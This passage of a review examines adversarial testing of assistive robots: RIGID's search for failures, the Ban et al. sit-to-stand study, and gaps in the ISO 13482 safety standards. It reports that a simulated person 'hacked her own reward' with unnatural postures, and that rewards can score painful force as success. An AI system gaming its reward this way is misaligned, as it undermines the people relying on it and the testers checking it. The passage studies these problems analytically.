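He et al. write that the existing methods improved robustness, but PALM's area is larger than that of ordinary training. Training with three people reduced the area slightly but lowered the success rate by 17 points. Neither difference in area means much, because the search is partly random and two robots that differed only in their random starting values had different frontiers. The clearest result is that retraining on the failures reduced the area by a quarter without lowering the success rate. The comparison somewhat favors the retrained robot, since only it had practiced with the kind of adversaries used in the test. Its area was still 0.473, so many failures remain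 to be found.

### Eight novices and one saboteur

To compare the search with real people, the researchers tested two of the ordinary robots in virtual reality. Eight people who had never worked with the robot in virtual reality watched a few successful attempts, then let it scratch their simulated arm while they moved in their own way. One of the researchers then deliberately tried to make the robot collide with the simulated body. All the points lay below the frontiers, so at any given level of naturalness the search had found worse failures than the novices or the researcher.

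This is good evidence that an automated search finds failures that people miss in a short session, but the search can miss failures too. When He and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a different statistical measure of naturalness, the new search did worse in some cases but also found failures that the original had missed.

Fifteen other novices compared moments from the search with moments from the virtual-reality sessions that had similar naturalness values. They saw no large difference in how closely the two resembled the original person's movements, so the discriminator's naturalness values roughly matched their judgments.

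The researchers conclude that the measure predicts how a robot will do in deployment, but the evidence is thin. The second robot had the smaller area, and the researcher who tried to make the robots fail reported that the first was easier to break, because extending an arm sent it into an unstable spin. The measure therefore ranked two robots correctly, judging by one person's impression, in a setting where no robot touched anybody.

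### Harm that the reward ignores

RIGID's biggest limitation is that it measures failure by the robot's own reward. The scratching policy from Assistax earned a high reward even though it pressed painfully hard on a patient's arm. If a patient's movement led a robot to press like that, a search using the same reward would score it as fairly good assistance, and training would do little to make the adversary repeat the movement. A badly wrong reward can even steer the adversary away from failures. Tien and colleagues' learned reward gave high scores for a spoon behind the patient's head, so an adversary trained to lower that reward would learn movements that keep the spoon from going there.

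He and colleagues encountered this problem before they began the search. Assistive Gym's reward did not fully account for the robot swinging its arm around and touching the person in unwanted places, so they increased the penalty for being far from the person and added one for hitting any part of the body other than the arms. Without these changes, the search would have given such contact less weight or missed it.

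They also asked five people to judge pairs of recordings with similar naturalness but different failure scores, and these people found the robot more dangerous in the recordings with higher scores. Low reward therefore tended to go with danger, but this comparison would not have revealed dangerous attempts that received a high reward. A developer could look for those by recording contact forces separately, or by running the search again with force in place of the reward. This works for any harm that somebody has thought of and the simulator can measure.

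### People with different bodies

"Natural" in these experiments means similar to the original simulated person. A patient with a tremor moves differently, so the discriminator would probably rate her movements as unnatural. If those movements made the robot fail, the failure would appear on the left of the plot, among those a developer is inclined to dismiss. He and colleagues suggest using recordings of real people, and ten minutes might be enough for this task. Their discriminator also scores each moment separately, so it can't detect a strange sequence of ordinary poses.

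*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, October 2026) varied the person's physical abilities directly. A two-armed robot helps someone stand up from a chair by placing its arms under their armpits and lifting. The simulated person cooperates, and she is rewarded in training for resembling motion-capture recordings of six people, varying her movements between attempts, and making progress toward standing, such as raising her head.

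The naturalness term was essential. Without it, the simulated person hacked her own reward by adopting unnatural postures that no longer fitted the robot's assistance. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, her movements scored at most 0.003, compared with 0.384 for the full method. A robot that practiced with her would learn to assist movements that real people are unlikely to make.

To simulate weakness, Ban and colleagues reduced the maximum strength of all her joints. They trained three robots on the same number of demonstrations and tested each in 300 cases, with people at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of full strength:

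| Strength of the people in training | Success | Failures in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 25% | 95.7% | 13 |
| Only 25% | 94.0% | 18 |
| Only 100% | 90.3% | 29 |

A robot that practiced only with strong people failed more than twice as often as one that practiced with both strong and weak people. Practicing only with weak people worked almost as well as practicing with both, perhaps because weak people need more help and leave less room for error. The gap between the top two rows is too small to rely on.

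If a simulated person could stand up alone, any robot would appear to succeed. To check for this, the researchers repeated 60 successful attempts but made the robot stop lifting partway. The simulated person failed to get up in all 60.

The robot in this study learns by imitating a scripted controller's successful attempts instead of learning from a reward, so the definition of success determines what it learns. An attempt succeeds if the person's head is high enough and the hips are nearly straight. The definition does not include how hard the robot pulls, so an attempt that lifted the person painfully would still count as a success. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not regulate force directly.

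Scaling every joint by the same factor is also a crude model of disability, since a stroke often weakens one side of the body. The simulated person always tries to stand, whereas a frightened person may push back. On a real robot, the policy did not reliably raise the robot's arms high enough for a manikin. After further training on five real demonstrations totaling a little over six minutes, it helped one able-bodied participant stand up while an operator held an emergency stop. The researchers give no success rate for this test.

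### What the safety standard asks a maker to check

No law requires makers to run a search like RIGID, but an international safety standard, ISO 13482, covers robots in close contact with people. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), applies to robots that fetch things, support people physically or carry them, but not to medical devices. It requires makers to assess risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Its clauses cover batteries, robot motion, contact with moving parts, navigation errors, "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions" (clause 5.12), and verification and validation. According to the introduction, future editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

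*Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the UK's national standards body, BSI, explains the standard's clause on decisions using the example of a robot that carries people. The robot should make sure that its passenger is seated correctly before it moves. The guide also notes that compliance is voluntary and that the standard does not cover ethical issues.

The companion document on testing, ISO's *Robotics* (2020), describes measurements of collision injuries, contact force, stability on slopes and stopping distances. It lists only one test for the reliability of autonomous decisions, object identification. None of the listed tests covers what a robot has learned to pursue, although makers choose tests based on their own risk assessment and can add one if they consider a learned reward a hazard.

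ISO's *Robotics* page lists a second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), still has a clause on autonomous decisions, with a section on verifying them, and adds material on cybersecurity and on robots that use elevators. None of its headings mentions machine learning or learned objectives. Its scope is also narrower for home use because it no longer mentions pets and property, which the 2014 edition includes where appropriate.

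ISO (2021) gives separate guidance on machine learning in machinery, but it covers only systems designed to act within specific limits and excludes AI in safety systems. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that the ISO robot standards evaluate physical behavior but not whether a robot can handle ambiguous instructions or recognize when to decline. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since one standard has a clause about wrong decisions, but it fits the published tests. A manufacturer could run all of these tests on the table-clearing robot and show that it recognizes a knife, stops for obstacles and limits its force, without finding out whether its reward penalizes pointing the blade at someone.
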